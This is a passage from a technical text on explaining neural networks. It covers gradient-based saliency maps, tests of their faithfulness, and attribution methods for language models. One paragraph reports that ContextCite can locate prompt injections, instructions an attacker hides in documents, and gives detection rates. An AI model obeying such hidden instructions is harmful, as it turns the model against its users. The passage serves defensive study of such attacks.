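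This "Rescale" rule also has a weakness. If a unit computes the smaller of two inputs, the rule gives that input all the credit and hides the role of the other. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore added a second rule, RevealCancel, which handles positive and negative contributions separately and comes closer to Shapley values.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, get around saturation with ordinary gradients. They take the gradient at every point on the straight line from a reference input *x*′ to the actual input *x*, average the results, and multiply by the distance travelled:

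IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*x*ᵢ dα

Along the path from no symptoms to both, fever and cough each equal α. The gradient for fever is 5 − 8α, which falls from 5 at the start to −3 at the end and averages +1. Cough also gets +1, so the scores add up to 2.

These equal the Shapley values with the same reference. QuadraSHAP averages the same expression, 5 − 8*t*, where *t* is the probability that the other symptom is present. The expressions match because, in a formula that contains only products of different features, a symptom at strength α has the same effect as one that is present with probability α. For other formulas, the two methods can give different results. With 8*x*₁²*x*₂ in place of 8*x*₁*x*₂, integrated gradients give fever −0.33 and cough +2.33, while both Shapley values stay at +1 because they use only the four possible patients.

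A program approximates the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total to within 5% of the correct value, and they recommend checking the total every time. The table compares the methods on the three-unit network for the patient with both symptoms.

| Method | Score for each symptom | Computation for one explanation |
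|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | −3 | One backward pass |
| Gradient × input | −3 | One backward pass |
| Occlusion | −3 | One run per covered region |
| Guided backpropagation | +5 | One backward pass |
| LRP, basic rule | −3 | One backward pass |
| LRP, positive contributions only | +1 | One backward pass |
| DeepLIFT | +1 | One backward pass and a run on the reference |
| Integrated gradients | +1 | 20 to 300 gradients |

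### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues doubted that experiments could settle which method is right. If covering the top-ranked pixels lowers a score, the cause may be that the network has never seen such a damaged picture. They listed properties that a good method should have instead:

- **Sensitivity:** if the input and the reference differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature's score is not zero.
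- **Implementation invariance:** two networks that give the same output for every input get the same explanations.

The other four correspond to Shapley's conditions: completeness (the scores add up to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′)), dummy (an unused feature scores zero), linearity (if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs) and symmetry.

Plain gradients and guided backpropagation violate sensitivity because of saturation. DeepLIFT and LRP violate implementation invariance because they replace derivatives with ratios of finite changes, for which the chain rule does not hold in general. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) justifies linearity with the example of several models that vote. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) argues that completeness gives the size and sign of a score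 their meaning.

Many paths lead from the reference to the input, and each defines a different method. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that guarantees symmetry. They acknowledge that Shapley's method, which averages over all the paths that change one feature at a time, also has all six properties, so the properties narrow the choice of method but don't settle it. For a function that returns the smaller of *x*₁ and *x*₂, when the inputs go from (0, 0) to (1, 3), integrated gradients give *x*₁ all the credit, while Shapley's method gives each feature half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

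They also don't exempt integrated gradients from Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility theorem.

Integrated gradients have still helped developers find mistakes. In a network that predicts whether molecules will act on a protein, several atoms got identical scores despite having different neighbours. Sundararajan and colleagues traced this to a design flaw that kept the network from telling such atoms apart. They also found that a model that sorts questions by the type of answer they need was using the name "charles" as evidence for a yes/no question.

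### Choosing the reference image

For images, the usual reference is a black picture. Sundararajan and colleagues give two conditions for a good reference. The network's score for it should be near zero, and it should contain no signal of its own. A photograph of a microscope, altered so that the network's score for "elephant" is zero, would meet only the first condition. An image of random noise meets both, but they found that black can give cleaner pictures of edges.

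With a black reference, the factor *x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ is zero for every black pixel, so the pixel scores zero however much the network relies on it. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a black ball on a white background, where the ball would never appear on the map. Gradient × input has the same flaw if black is coded as 0. In the sickness score, a reference patient with only a fever would likewise give fever a score of 0. Cough would get −3, and the explanation would cover only the step from 5 to 2.

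Shrikumar and colleagues suggest choosing a reference by asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For DNA, they shuffled each sequence several times, used each shuffled version as a reference and averaged the results. One could similarly average the scores from a black and a white reference image, though each pixel's score would then mix two comparisons.

### Noisy gradients

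Maps of plain gradients tend to look like scattered dots. Smilkov and colleagues moved an image by an amount too small for a person to see and found that the gradient at a single pixel swung widely, while the network's classification stayed correct throughout. They concluded that a local average means more than the gradient at one exact point. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image *n* times and averages the maps:

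*M̂*(*x*) = (1/*n*) Σ *M*(*x* + noise), with noise drawn from a normal distribution of standard deviation σ

A σ of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked best, and using more than 50 samples made little visible difference. Baehrens and colleagues had suggested a similar average in 2009, to limit the effect of outliers in the training data.

Smilkov and colleagues judged the results by eye on 200 images. They concede that the scattered dots might accurately show how the network works, in which case smoothing would make the map more plausible but less faithful. On the sickness formula, SmoothGrad leaves the gradient unchanged on average, because the gradient 5 − 8*x*₂ is a straight line and the noise cancels out. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) describes gradient maps as useful for quick inspection and debugging, but cites a 2018 finding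 by Adebayo and colleagues that attractive maps can fail to reflect a network's weights.

### Class activation maps and Grad-CAM

A convolutional network, the standard type for images until recently, produces grids called feature maps. Each grid records how strongly one learned pattern, such as fur or a wheel, is present at each position. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015) uses networks that add up each of the final feature maps *f*ₖ over all positions and then compute the score for class *c* as a weighted sum of the totals. Swapping the order of the two sums gives each position its own share of the score:

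*M*(*x*, *y*) = Σₖ *w*ₖ × *f*ₖ(*x*, *y*)

where *w*ₖ is the weight of pattern *k* for that class. This is a class activation map, or CAM. It costs almost nothing beyond the prediction itself, but it requires this particular design.

*Grad-CAM* (2016) extends the idea to other convolutional networks by using gradients in place of the weights:

αₖ = average over all positions of ∂*S*/∂*f*ₖ, and map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ × *f*ₖ)

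Suppose the pattern "pointed ear" has an average gradient of 0.8 for the class "cat", and "grass" has one of −0.3. A position with an ear response of 5 scores 0.8 × 5 = 4, while a position with a grass response of 4 scores −0.3 × 4 = −1.2. The ReLU turns the negative score into 0, so the map shows only evidence in favour of the class.

The map is coarse because the last feature maps are small. If they have 7 by 7 positions and the image is 224 pixels wide, each position covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels, and the map must be stretched to fit the image. Such a map can show that a network used the dog's head, but not whether it used the eye or the ear. Multiplying it by a guided backpropagation map adds detail, but as Shrikumar and colleagues point out, the product misses negative contributions, as guided backpropagation does.

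### Maps for vision transformers

Many newer image models are vision transformers, which cut the picture into patches. In each layer, every patch collects information from other patches, and attention weights determine how much it takes from each. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI scans, lists gradient-based and attention-based methods as the most common ways to explain image classifiers. Researchers run Grad-CAM on transformers by treating the patches as positions in a feature map. They also use attention rollout, which follows the attention weights from layer to layer. Rollout alone gives the same map for every class, so newer versions such as Gradient Attention Rollout and GMAR add the gradients of the class score. *Decision-Aware Attention Propagation for Vision Transformer Explainability* (2026) argues that gradients should shape how relevance moves between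 patches, whereas such hybrids often use them only to reweight parts of the attention.

The older methods are still in use. *Playing the network backward* (2026) compares plain gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients with a black reference, and LRP, and includes DeepLIFT only for convolutional networks. For transformers it adds AttnLRP, a form of relevance propagation with special rules for attention. Researchers also apply AttnLRP to language models.

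No method is yet reliable across all these designs. *HiLRP* (2026) tested 14 methods on ten architectures and found that none of the earlier ones was reliable on every family of vision transformer. Each method depends on a property of the network that a new design may lack. For example, Grad-CAM needs a grid of positions in the last layer, and two existing forms of relevance propagation keep the total relevance constant only if every patch can attend to every other. *HiLRP* proposes a competing method, so its comparison isn't neutral, but these failures follow from the methods' formulas.

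## Testing whether saliency maps reflect the model

A saliency map that outlines a bird does not confirm that the network recognised the bird, because an edge detector, a standard filter that marks sharp changes in brightness, also outlines the bird without using the network or any training data. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared saliency maps with an edge detector's output for a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs. Some methods, especially guided backpropagation, produced maps that looked strikingly like the edge detector's output. Most objects have clear outlines, so a map that only traces edges will usually look like a sensible explanation. A better test is to change the network and check whether the map changes too.

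### Random weights and shuffled labels

In the first test, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's trained weights with random numbers and computed a new map for the same image. They either started with the layer nearest the output and worked back until every layer was random, or randomised one layer at a time and left the others trained. A map that reflects what the network has learned should change.

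The second test used a network trained on shuffled image labels until it fitted more than 95% of them. The network can do this only by memorising the labels, so it does no better than chance on new images. Its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

They randomised an Inception network in 17 steps, and ran both tests on smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. To compare maps, they used:

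- rank correlation, which compares the order of the pixels' scores, once with the signs and once without
- the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and pattern patch by patch
- the correlation between the edge directions in the two maps

As a calibration, they compared gradient maps with random noise, and all of these measures came out at almost exactly zero.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. Their maps hardly changed however many layers had random weights. For a network that estimated children's ages from bone X-rays, guided backpropagation gave virtually the same map whether the network's weights were trained or completely random.

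The three-unit network for the sickness score shows how this can happen. Guided backpropagation gives each symptom +5 because it discards the third unit's negative weight of −8. Changing that weight to −1 raises the patient's score from 2 to 9 and moves the plain gradient from −3 to +4, but guided backpropagation still gives +5.

The signs of the scores from integrated gradients and gradient × input became unrelated to the original signs almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, but the bird remained visible in the map. Both methods multiply the gradient by the pixel's value or by its difference from a reference value, usually black, so the map of a white digit on a black background keeps the digit's shape whatever the weights are.

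### Why an untrained network can trace edges

Adebayo and colleagues explain the resemblance to edge detection with a network that has one convolutional layer. It slides a filter of 3 by 3 weights over a grey image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The gradient for a pixel is

∂*l*/∂*x*ᵢⱼ = Σₖₗ *a*ᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₗ × *w*ₖₗ

where *l* is the output, *w* contains the filter's weights, and *a* is 1 at positions where the ReLU is active and 0 elsewhere. The gradient therefore depends only on which of the nine positions around the pixel are active. In an evenly lit area they are all alike, so every pixel gets the same gradient. Near an edge the pattern differs.

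Suppose the filter has weights of 1 in its left column, 0 in the middle and −0.5 on the right, and the picture has a dark left half (brightness 0.2) and a bright right half (brightness 1). Within either half, the filter's output is positive, so the ReLU is active. Where the filter straddles the boundary, its output is 3 × 0.2 − 1.5 × 1 = −0.9, so the ReLU is inactive. The gradient is 1.5 away from the boundary, but −1.5 in the two dark columns nearest it and +3 in the two nearest bright ones. The map therefore shows a line along the boundary, even though the filter is untrained. Something similar may happen in networks with many layers, but Adebayo and colleagues did not prove this.

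### Objections to the randomisation tests

A test's result can depend on the task. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that when a digit is the only thing in a picture, the correct map for a trained network may look much like the map for a random one. They designed tasks in which the two should differ. In one, each picture contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or circle. One network had to name the digit, and another had to say which shape was present, if any. Both were 99% accurate. Guided backpropagation highlighted the object each network needed, and its maps clearly differed from those of a random network. It did the same for pairs of photographs, such as an espresso beside a baboon, when only the espresso determined the label.

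The result of a randomisation test also depends on the type of data. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) randomised an image network and a language model that classified film reviews. On images, integrated gradients maps kept much of their structure, but leaving out the multiplication by the input roughly halved the structural similarity (SSIM) between the maps from before and after randomisation. On text, the scores became unrelated to the original ones with or without the multiplication. Each word enters the model as a long list of numbers, and adding up the scores over that list probably cancels most of the multiplication's effect.

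Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the test to rank methods. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did badly on it. But when Binder and colleagues blurred the regions each method ranked highest, these methods were clearly better than plain gradients and integrated gradients at finding regions that mattered to the output.

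They give two reasons for the discrepancy. One is that SSIM favours noisy maps. It depends on how two maps vary together, and random maps don't vary together, so a method that returned pure noise would get an almost perfect score. Plain gradients are noisy, which helps them in this test.

The other reason is that randomising the top layers leaves part of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no upper layer can use it, and a faithful map should leave it blank before and after randomisation. Strongly active units also tend to remain influential. If one group of units is ten times as active as another of the same size, and its total contribution under random weights is positive, the weaker group's contribution is at least as large only about 3% of the time. Many networks also have skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged. When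 Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer in such a network, its outputs remained strongly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful map should have changed only a little.

These critics accept that a good explanation should depend on the model. A map that stays the same while the network's output changes completely can't explain that output. This still counts against guided backpropagation on bone X-rays and ordinary photographs, but it doesn't show that the method fails on every task. Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to check whether randomisation has an effect, not to compare methods by the size of the effect. Passing the test is also weak evidence of faithfulness. In *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), a benchmark on satellite and aerial images, random maps averaged 0.97 on a randomisation metric, higher than any real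 method.

### Removing pixels and retraining

Erasure, which deletes the top-ranked pixels, is a more direct test, but the network may do worse only because it has never seen such damaged pictures. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used image network, fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. But a new network trained on images damaged the same way was 63.5% accurate, so the damaged images still contained most of the useful information.

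Their test, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), therefore removes the top-ranked pixels from both the training and the test images and trains new networks from scratch. Lower accuracy in the new networks means the map was better at finding useful pixels. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 versions of the methods on three datasets and trained five networks for each condition. The table shows accuracy after removing the top 90% of pixels.

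| How the pixels were ranked | Birdsnap (birds) | Food-101 (dishes) | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 66.7% | 84.5% | 76.7% |
| At random | 38.1% | 68.4% | 63.5% |
| Edge detector | 44.3% | 69.6% | 65.9% |
| Plain gradient | 56.1% | 78.4% | 66.8% |
| Integrated gradients | 60.3% | 80.9% | 68.2% |
| Guided backpropagation | 59.8% | 75.7% | 70.4% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 12.4% | 8.3% | 11.1% |
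| VarGrad | 9.2% | 15.7% | 10.4% |

The three basic methods did worse than a random ranking. Ordinary SmoothGrad was no better, and on Birdsnap its networks were still 65.0% accurate. SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, did far better than everything else.

The basic methods did poorly partly because they rank pixels by signed scores. A pixel with a strongly negative gradient ranks last, even though the output is very sensitive to it. When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores, the methods did slightly better than random.

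Another problem with ROAR is that the retrained network may use different features from the original. For the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow behind them, a faithful map would highlight the snow. But a network retrained without the snow could learn to recognise the animals, and its accuracy might hardly fall, so the faithful map would get a poor score.

The shape of the removed area also affects accuracy after retraining. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) removed half of each picture in a dataset of birds. Retrained networks were 71.0% accurate when the missing pixels were scattered at random, but only 28.2% accurate when they formed one randomly placed rectangle. Neither pattern contains any information about a model. The accuracies differ because a network can guess scattered missing pixels from their neighbours, but can't do the same when a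 rectangle covers a bird's whole head.

Blurring a saliency map makes its highlighted areas more compact without adding information about the network, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. It also improved the score in 78 of 81 comparisons on ROAD, a later test designed to remove other biases from ROAR. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tend to remove whole objects, so some of their advantage may come from the shape of the highlighted areas.

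### The choice of what to fill in

Retraining takes a lot of compute, so most benchmarks keep the original network and remove pixels step by step, starting with those the map ranks highest. In this test, called deletion, a steep fall in the network's confidence suggests that the map has found pixels the network relies on. Insertion starts from an empty image and restores the top-ranked pixels first, so a fast rise in confidence suggests the same. Both tests need a replacement for missing pixels.

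In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) tested more than 15 methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs and found that the methods' ranking on the deletion test changed greatly depending on what replaced the deleted pixels. They also proved that this happens even in a linear model. Suppose one pixel has a weight of 3 and a value of 0.1, and another has a weight of 1 and a value of 0.9. Setting them to zero changes the output by 0.3 and 0.9, so the second pixel matters more. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 changes it by 1.5 and 0.5 on average, so the first matters more. Gradient × input, integrated gradients and occlusion are the best methods when pixels are set to zero, while plain gradients and SmoothGrad are the best when noise is added.

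Insertion gave a more stable order, but 80% of its score came from images that were still very unlike the training data. None of the usual fillings removed information well while keeping the images realistic. Picard and colleagues propose an artificial image, computed for each network, that activates none of the features in the network's second-to-last layer.

Vision transformers can run with a patch left out of the attention calculation, so nothing has to be put in its place. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* compared leaving patches out with replacing them with black on 116 breast MRI scans. With black patches, the average confidence during deletion was between 0.346 and 0.358 for every method and 0.355 for a random order, so the test could hardly distinguish them. With patches left out, the average confidence was 0.512 for the random order and 0.336 for both Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention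 Rollout.

Part of that advantage came from computing Grad-CAM's maps for a specific class. When the researchers averaged the maps over all classes, Grad-CAM's score worsened to 0.475, compared with 0.413 for ordinary attention rollout (lower is better). The classifier was only 57% accurate, so the methods might rank differently on a more accurate one.

### Planting a known cue

Researchers can avoid removing pixels by training a network to use a cue they have chosen, then checking whether the maps highlight it. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) trained networks to distinguish horses from zebras, with a watermark on some of the images as a cue for "zebra". It then ranked 12 kinds of image segment by their average LRP score. With watermarks on 25% of the images, the watermark's average rank was about 2.3, although relying on it changed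 the network's accuracy by only 3.6 percentage points. At the highest proportion, the rank was about 1.5 and the change was 50 points, because the network relied only on the watermark. The maps therefore revealed the shortcut even when it had little effect on accuracy.

A saliency map can highlight a watermark even if the network hasn't learned to use it. *Feature salience* (2026) compared networks trained on three kinds of data: images in which a watermark predicted the label, images in which it was equally common in both classes, and images without watermarks. When the researchers added a watermark to test images, all five attribution methods highlighted it strongly for all three networks. The maps looked much like the output of an edge filter.

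This doesn't quite show that the maps were wrong. A high-contrast mark may affect a network's output even if it was useless in training, and a faithful map should then include it. But a developer who found the mark on a map could not conclude that the network had learned a shortcut. Comparing the network with one trained without the cue would be more informative, as in the horse and zebra experiment, which varied the proportion of watermarked images.

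### Comparing maps with experts' outlines

In medicine, a common test is whether a map highlights the area a specialist would mark. One measure divides the overlap between the two areas by the total area they cover. If each covers 100 pixels and they share 50, the score is 50/150, or 33%. Another, called the pointing game, checks only whether the map's highest-scoring pixel falls inside the specialist's outline.

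Saporta and colleagues ran such a test on chest X-rays in 2022. According to *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026), every saliency method they evaluated, including Grad-CAM, was substantially worse than radiologists at locating the findings, and the gap varied between conditions. This result is a good reason not to use the maps to find disease, but it is weaker evidence that they misrepresent the network, whose prediction may not have relied on the disease. If the network recognises a collapsed lung by the drain that doctors have already inserted, a faithful map should highlight the drain and will get a low score. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) makes the same point about photographs.

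A saliency map that agrees well with an outline isn't necessarily faithful to the model either. In one malignant breast scan, all the methods that explain a specific class highlighted the tumour. Yet across the test scans, Grad-CAM had an average deletion score of 0.336, while HiResCAM, a variant meant to be more faithful, had 0.417. Measured agreement also depends on technical choices. In *Unpacking the Evaluators* (2026), switching between two formulations of the same metrics changed which kind of expert annotation some methods' maps appeared to match best.

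### No consistent winner

Large benchmarks combine many of these tests, and the results conflict from one test to another. LATEC (2024) compared 17 methods on 20 metrics, in 7,560 combinations of method, metric and other settings, and found that conflicting metrics made the rankings unreliable. *Ranking XAI Methods for Head and Neck Cancer Outcome Prediction* (2026) compared 13 methods on 20 metrics, and each method's rank varied widely between metrics. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Tomsett and colleagues in which the method that ranked first on one faithfulness metric often ranked last on another.

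The table shows the best method on several metrics from two of the benchmarks. Higher scores are better on every metric except deletion, where lower scores are better.

| Images | Metric | Best method |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial | Faithfulness estimate | Occlusion, 0.73 |
| Satellite and aerial | Iterative removal of features | Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT, 0.61 |
| Breast MRI | Deletion | Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout, 0.336 |
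| Breast MRI | Deletion, first 30% only | Gradient Attention Rollout, 0.110 |
| Breast MRI | Insertion | Grad-CAM, 0.637 |

Grad-CAM and occlusion often do well, but neither is consistently the best. In the head and neck study, Grad-CAM and similar methods often highlighted areas outside the tumour, while occlusion, LIME and Kernel SHAP located the tumour wrongly or incompletely. Occlusion also has a built-in advantage on deletion tests because they work in almost the same way. *DocXEval* (2026), which tested explanations for models that read documents, found occlusion and integrated gradients among the three most consistent methods, but many of the differences between methods were not statistically significant.

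A developer who needs saliency maps should therefore test several methods on their network and compare them with a random map and an edge detector. If a method can't beat those two, its maps provide no evidence about what the network has learned.

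## Attribution methods applied to language models

A risk model or an image classifier gives one output per case, but a language model gives a series of them. It reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. It then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process, so a reply of 200 tokens consists of 200 predictions.

To apply LIME or SHAP to a language model, one must first choose a single number to explain, usually the probability that the model would write the same reply, or one sentence of it, after a change to the input. The input may contain thousands of tokens, and they interact strongly. For example, "never" and "fails" both sound negative, but "never fails" is praise. No word stands for "absent", and deleting text can change the meaning of what remains. In "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York.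 He sometimes visits San Francisco", removing the second sentence makes "He" refer to John. Each altered input also requires another run of a model with billions of weights, so LIME's usual thousands of samples require a lot of computation.

### ContextCite: the sentences behind a statement

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for finding which parts of the documents given to a language model led it to write a particular statement. An ordinary citation points to text that supports a statement, but ContextCite should also find a sentence that the model misread, which led to the statement without supporting it.

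The method takes the documents, the question and the finished reply, and usually treats each sentence of the documents as a feature:

1. Delete each sentence with a probability of one half. Repeat this to make at least 32 altered versions of the documents.
2. Run the model on each version and record the probability *p* that it would write the original statement.
3. Convert each probability to log-odds, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which suit a sum of weights better because they have no upper or lower limit.
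4. Fit a Lasso regression that predicts the log-odds from the sentences present. Its weights are the attributions.

This is LIME with equal weight on every altered input, so the surrogate has to fit all combinations of deletions, not just those close to the full text.

In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences, and 32 versions of the text were enough to fit the surrogate. An ordinary regression would need at least as many cases as sentences. Lasso can work with a number of cases that grows roughly as *k* log *d*, where *d* is the number of sentences and *k* is the number that matter. Here *k* was two, and the effect of removing both sentences was about the sum of the effects of removing each one separately.

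Thirty-two runs take about 32 times as much computation as the reply, but they can happen in parallel, and the same runs can explain every other statement in the reply. *AttriBoT* (2024) reduces the computation needed for a simpler method, removing one source at a time, by using a smaller model to select which sources to test with the large model.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite's faithfulness on news summaries and questions about Wikipedia articles. Deleting its top-ranked sentences lowered the probability of the statement at least as much as deleting those chosen by gradients, attention weights, similarity of meaning or removing one sentence at a time. Its scores also predicted well which random deletions would lower that probability most. Attention weights did almost as well on Llama-3-8B but poorly on Phi-3-mini.

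ContextCite can also help find prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a document. In one test, the hidden instruction was the top-ranked source in 90 of 91 successful attacks. In two much smaller tests on Phi-3-mini, the rates were 90% and 85%. When Phi-3-mini refused to summarise one article, ContextCite ranked a sentence about a protester who had set himself on fire above the hidden instruction. This was probably correct, because the model also refused when the article contained no hidden instruction.

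The linear surrogate is less reliable when several sentences contain the same information, because deleting one of them changes little. Gradients have the same saturation problem. ContextCite can also miss indirect sources. If a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the second sentence follows from the first, so the method may find no source for it in the documents. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest keeping a few altered versions out of the regression to check how well the surrogate predicts them.

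### SPEX and ProxySPEX: a few interactions among many words

A linear surrogate adds up a separate weight for each word, so it can't represent how "never" reverses the meaning of "fails" in "never fails". Adding a term for every combination of words is impractical because 1,000 words form almost 500,000 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) searches for the few large interactions without listing all the possible ones.

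SPEX writes the model's output as a sum with one term for each group of words:

*f*(*S*) = Σ (−1)^|*S* ∩ *T*| × *F*(*T*)

Here *S* is the set of words left in the text, the sum runs over every group *T*, and *F*(*T*) is the size of that group's term. The sign depends on whether *S* contains an even or odd number of the group's words. This is a Fourier transform for features that are either on or off. For the sickness score, the constant is 3, each symptom has a term of −0.5 and the pair has a term of −2. These terms give the same contributions as the purified additive model.

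To find the large terms, SPEX hides words in carefully chosen patterns:

1. It runs the model on 256 patterns, chosen so that a transform of the outputs sorts all the terms into 256 bins and gives the total of each bin. Since few terms are large, many bins contain just one large term.
2. It switches a selection of words in all 256 patterns, hiding those that were visible and showing those that were hidden. A term changes sign if its group contains an odd number of the switched words. After enough switches, the sequence of signs identifies the group. The selections come from an error-correcting code, originally designed to recover messages from noisy channels, so the small terms in a bin do less harm.
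3. It repeats the process with two other random sortings. Whenever it identifies a term, it subtracts that term from the other bins, which may expose another.

For a text of 900 words, this takes 50 switches and 3 × 256 × 51 = 39,168 runs of the model. The output lists single words and groups of usually no more than five words, each with a positive or negative score.

Kang and colleagues measured faithfulness by *R*², the share of the variation in the model's output that a surrogate reproduces when words are hidden at random. A perfect surrogate scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. The best additive model of the sickness score reaches only 0.11.

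| Text | SPEX | LIME | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Film reviews, 256–511 words | 0.76 | 0.62 | −6.77 |
| Film reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 |
| Questions that need several articles, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | −0.31 |
| Questions that need counting or arithmetic, 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.46 | −0.23 |

Shapley values have to add up to the output for the full text, but they need not predict the output for other combinations of words, so SHAP's negative figures don't mean that it computed them wrongly. Even on the sickness score, SHAP with a symptom-free reference has an *R*² of −0.78. SPEX does better than LIME throughout, but on the longer texts it still leaves between a quarter and almost half of the variation unexplained. The test also hides about half the words, which produces texts that the model would rarely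 receive in normal use.

One case study tested GPT-4o mini on a modified trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people. The model wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time when asked whether it is true that "you should not pull the lever". SHAP attributed the error most strongly to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a harmful interaction among both occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the problem.

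*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of runs by using a pattern in these interactions. When a group of words has a large term, the smaller groups within it usually do too. In two tasks, when one word was dropped from a group with a large term, the remaining group also had a large term more than 80% of the time on average. Boosted trees learn such patterns well because each split can build on an earlier one. ProxySPEX hides words at random, trains boosted trees to predict the model's outputs, and calculates the trees' Fourier terms exactly. About 200 terms are usually enough.

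ProxySPEX matched SPEX's faithfulness with about a tenth of the runs. Across four datasets, it was roughly 15% to 25% more faithful than a linear surrogate. For 100 features, these comparisons used at most about 5,300 runs. Butler and colleagues confirmed in a simulation that the trees do worse when a large interaction has no smaller interactions among the same features. Greedy trees have the same difficulty with the version of the sickness score in which patients with both symptoms score 0.

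Interactions are also harder to read than single scores. For a question with 128 sentences of context, SPEX's strongest three-way interaction was between exactly the three sentences people had marked as necessary. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that such annotations are flat sets, whereas SPEX produces logical combinations. The match is therefore better evidence that SPEX chose the right sentences than that it combined them correctly.

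### AttnLRP: relevance through attention layers

Someone who has the model's weights can avoid most of these runs. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides an output among the inputs in one backward pass, but its standard rules don't fit attention. An attention layer gives each token a weighted average of values from other tokens. The network also computes the weights from the text, using a function called softmax that makes them positive and ensures that they add up to 1. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, derived new rules for these steps:

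- **Products:** when the network multiplies an attention weight by a value, each gets half of the product's relevance.
- **Softmax:** input *i* gets *x*ᵢ × (*R*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ × Σ *R*ⱼ), where *x*ᵢ is the input, *s*ᵢ is the resulting attention weight, and the *R*s are the relevances of the attention weights.
- **Normalisation:** layers that rescale a token's numbers pass relevance back unchanged.

Suppose a token averages two words, with 80% of the weight on a word with value 5 and 20% on a word with value 10. The result is 4 + 2 = 6. If the relevance to divide is also 6, the first word's value and attention weight get 2 each, and the second word's get 1 each. If the softmax inputs were 1.39 and 0, the first input gets 1.39 × (2 − 0.8 × 3) = −0.55. This is negative because more attention to the first word would pull the average down towards 5. The second input gets 0, and a bias term absorbs the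 remaining 3.55.

The method explains one chosen output, such as the next word, by giving every input token a positive or negative score. A memory-saving version needs two forward passes and one backward pass, however long the text is.

To measure faithfulness, Achtibat and colleagues replaced tokens step by step, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least relevant. If the ranking is good, the model's output falls quickly in the first case and slowly in the second. The table shows the area between the two curves for Llama 2 7B; a larger area is better.

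| Method | Film reviews | Next word in Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Gradient × input | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| Attention rollout | −0.64 | −3.49 |
| Attention rollout with gradients | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| Earlier LRP for transformers | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 |

Kernel SHAP is missing because it required too much computation to run on these models. AttnLRP clearly leads on both tasks, but the test has the usual weakness of erasure tests, because the damaged texts are unlike normal ones. *Revisiting LRP* points out that existing LRP methods for transformers also ignore the part of the network that encodes each token's position, so they lose the relevance that belongs to word order.

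### Which input mattered and what the network computed

If a language model correctly adds 27 and 15, ContextCite, SPEX and AttnLRP could all show that both numbers mattered, but none of them would show whether the network carried a digit, estimated the total or recalled a memorised answer. Methods that use only outputs cannot distinguish two networks that reach the same answers in different ways. Sundararajan and colleagues considered this property, called implementation invariance, desirable, and it is for someone who only wants to know how the output depends on the input.

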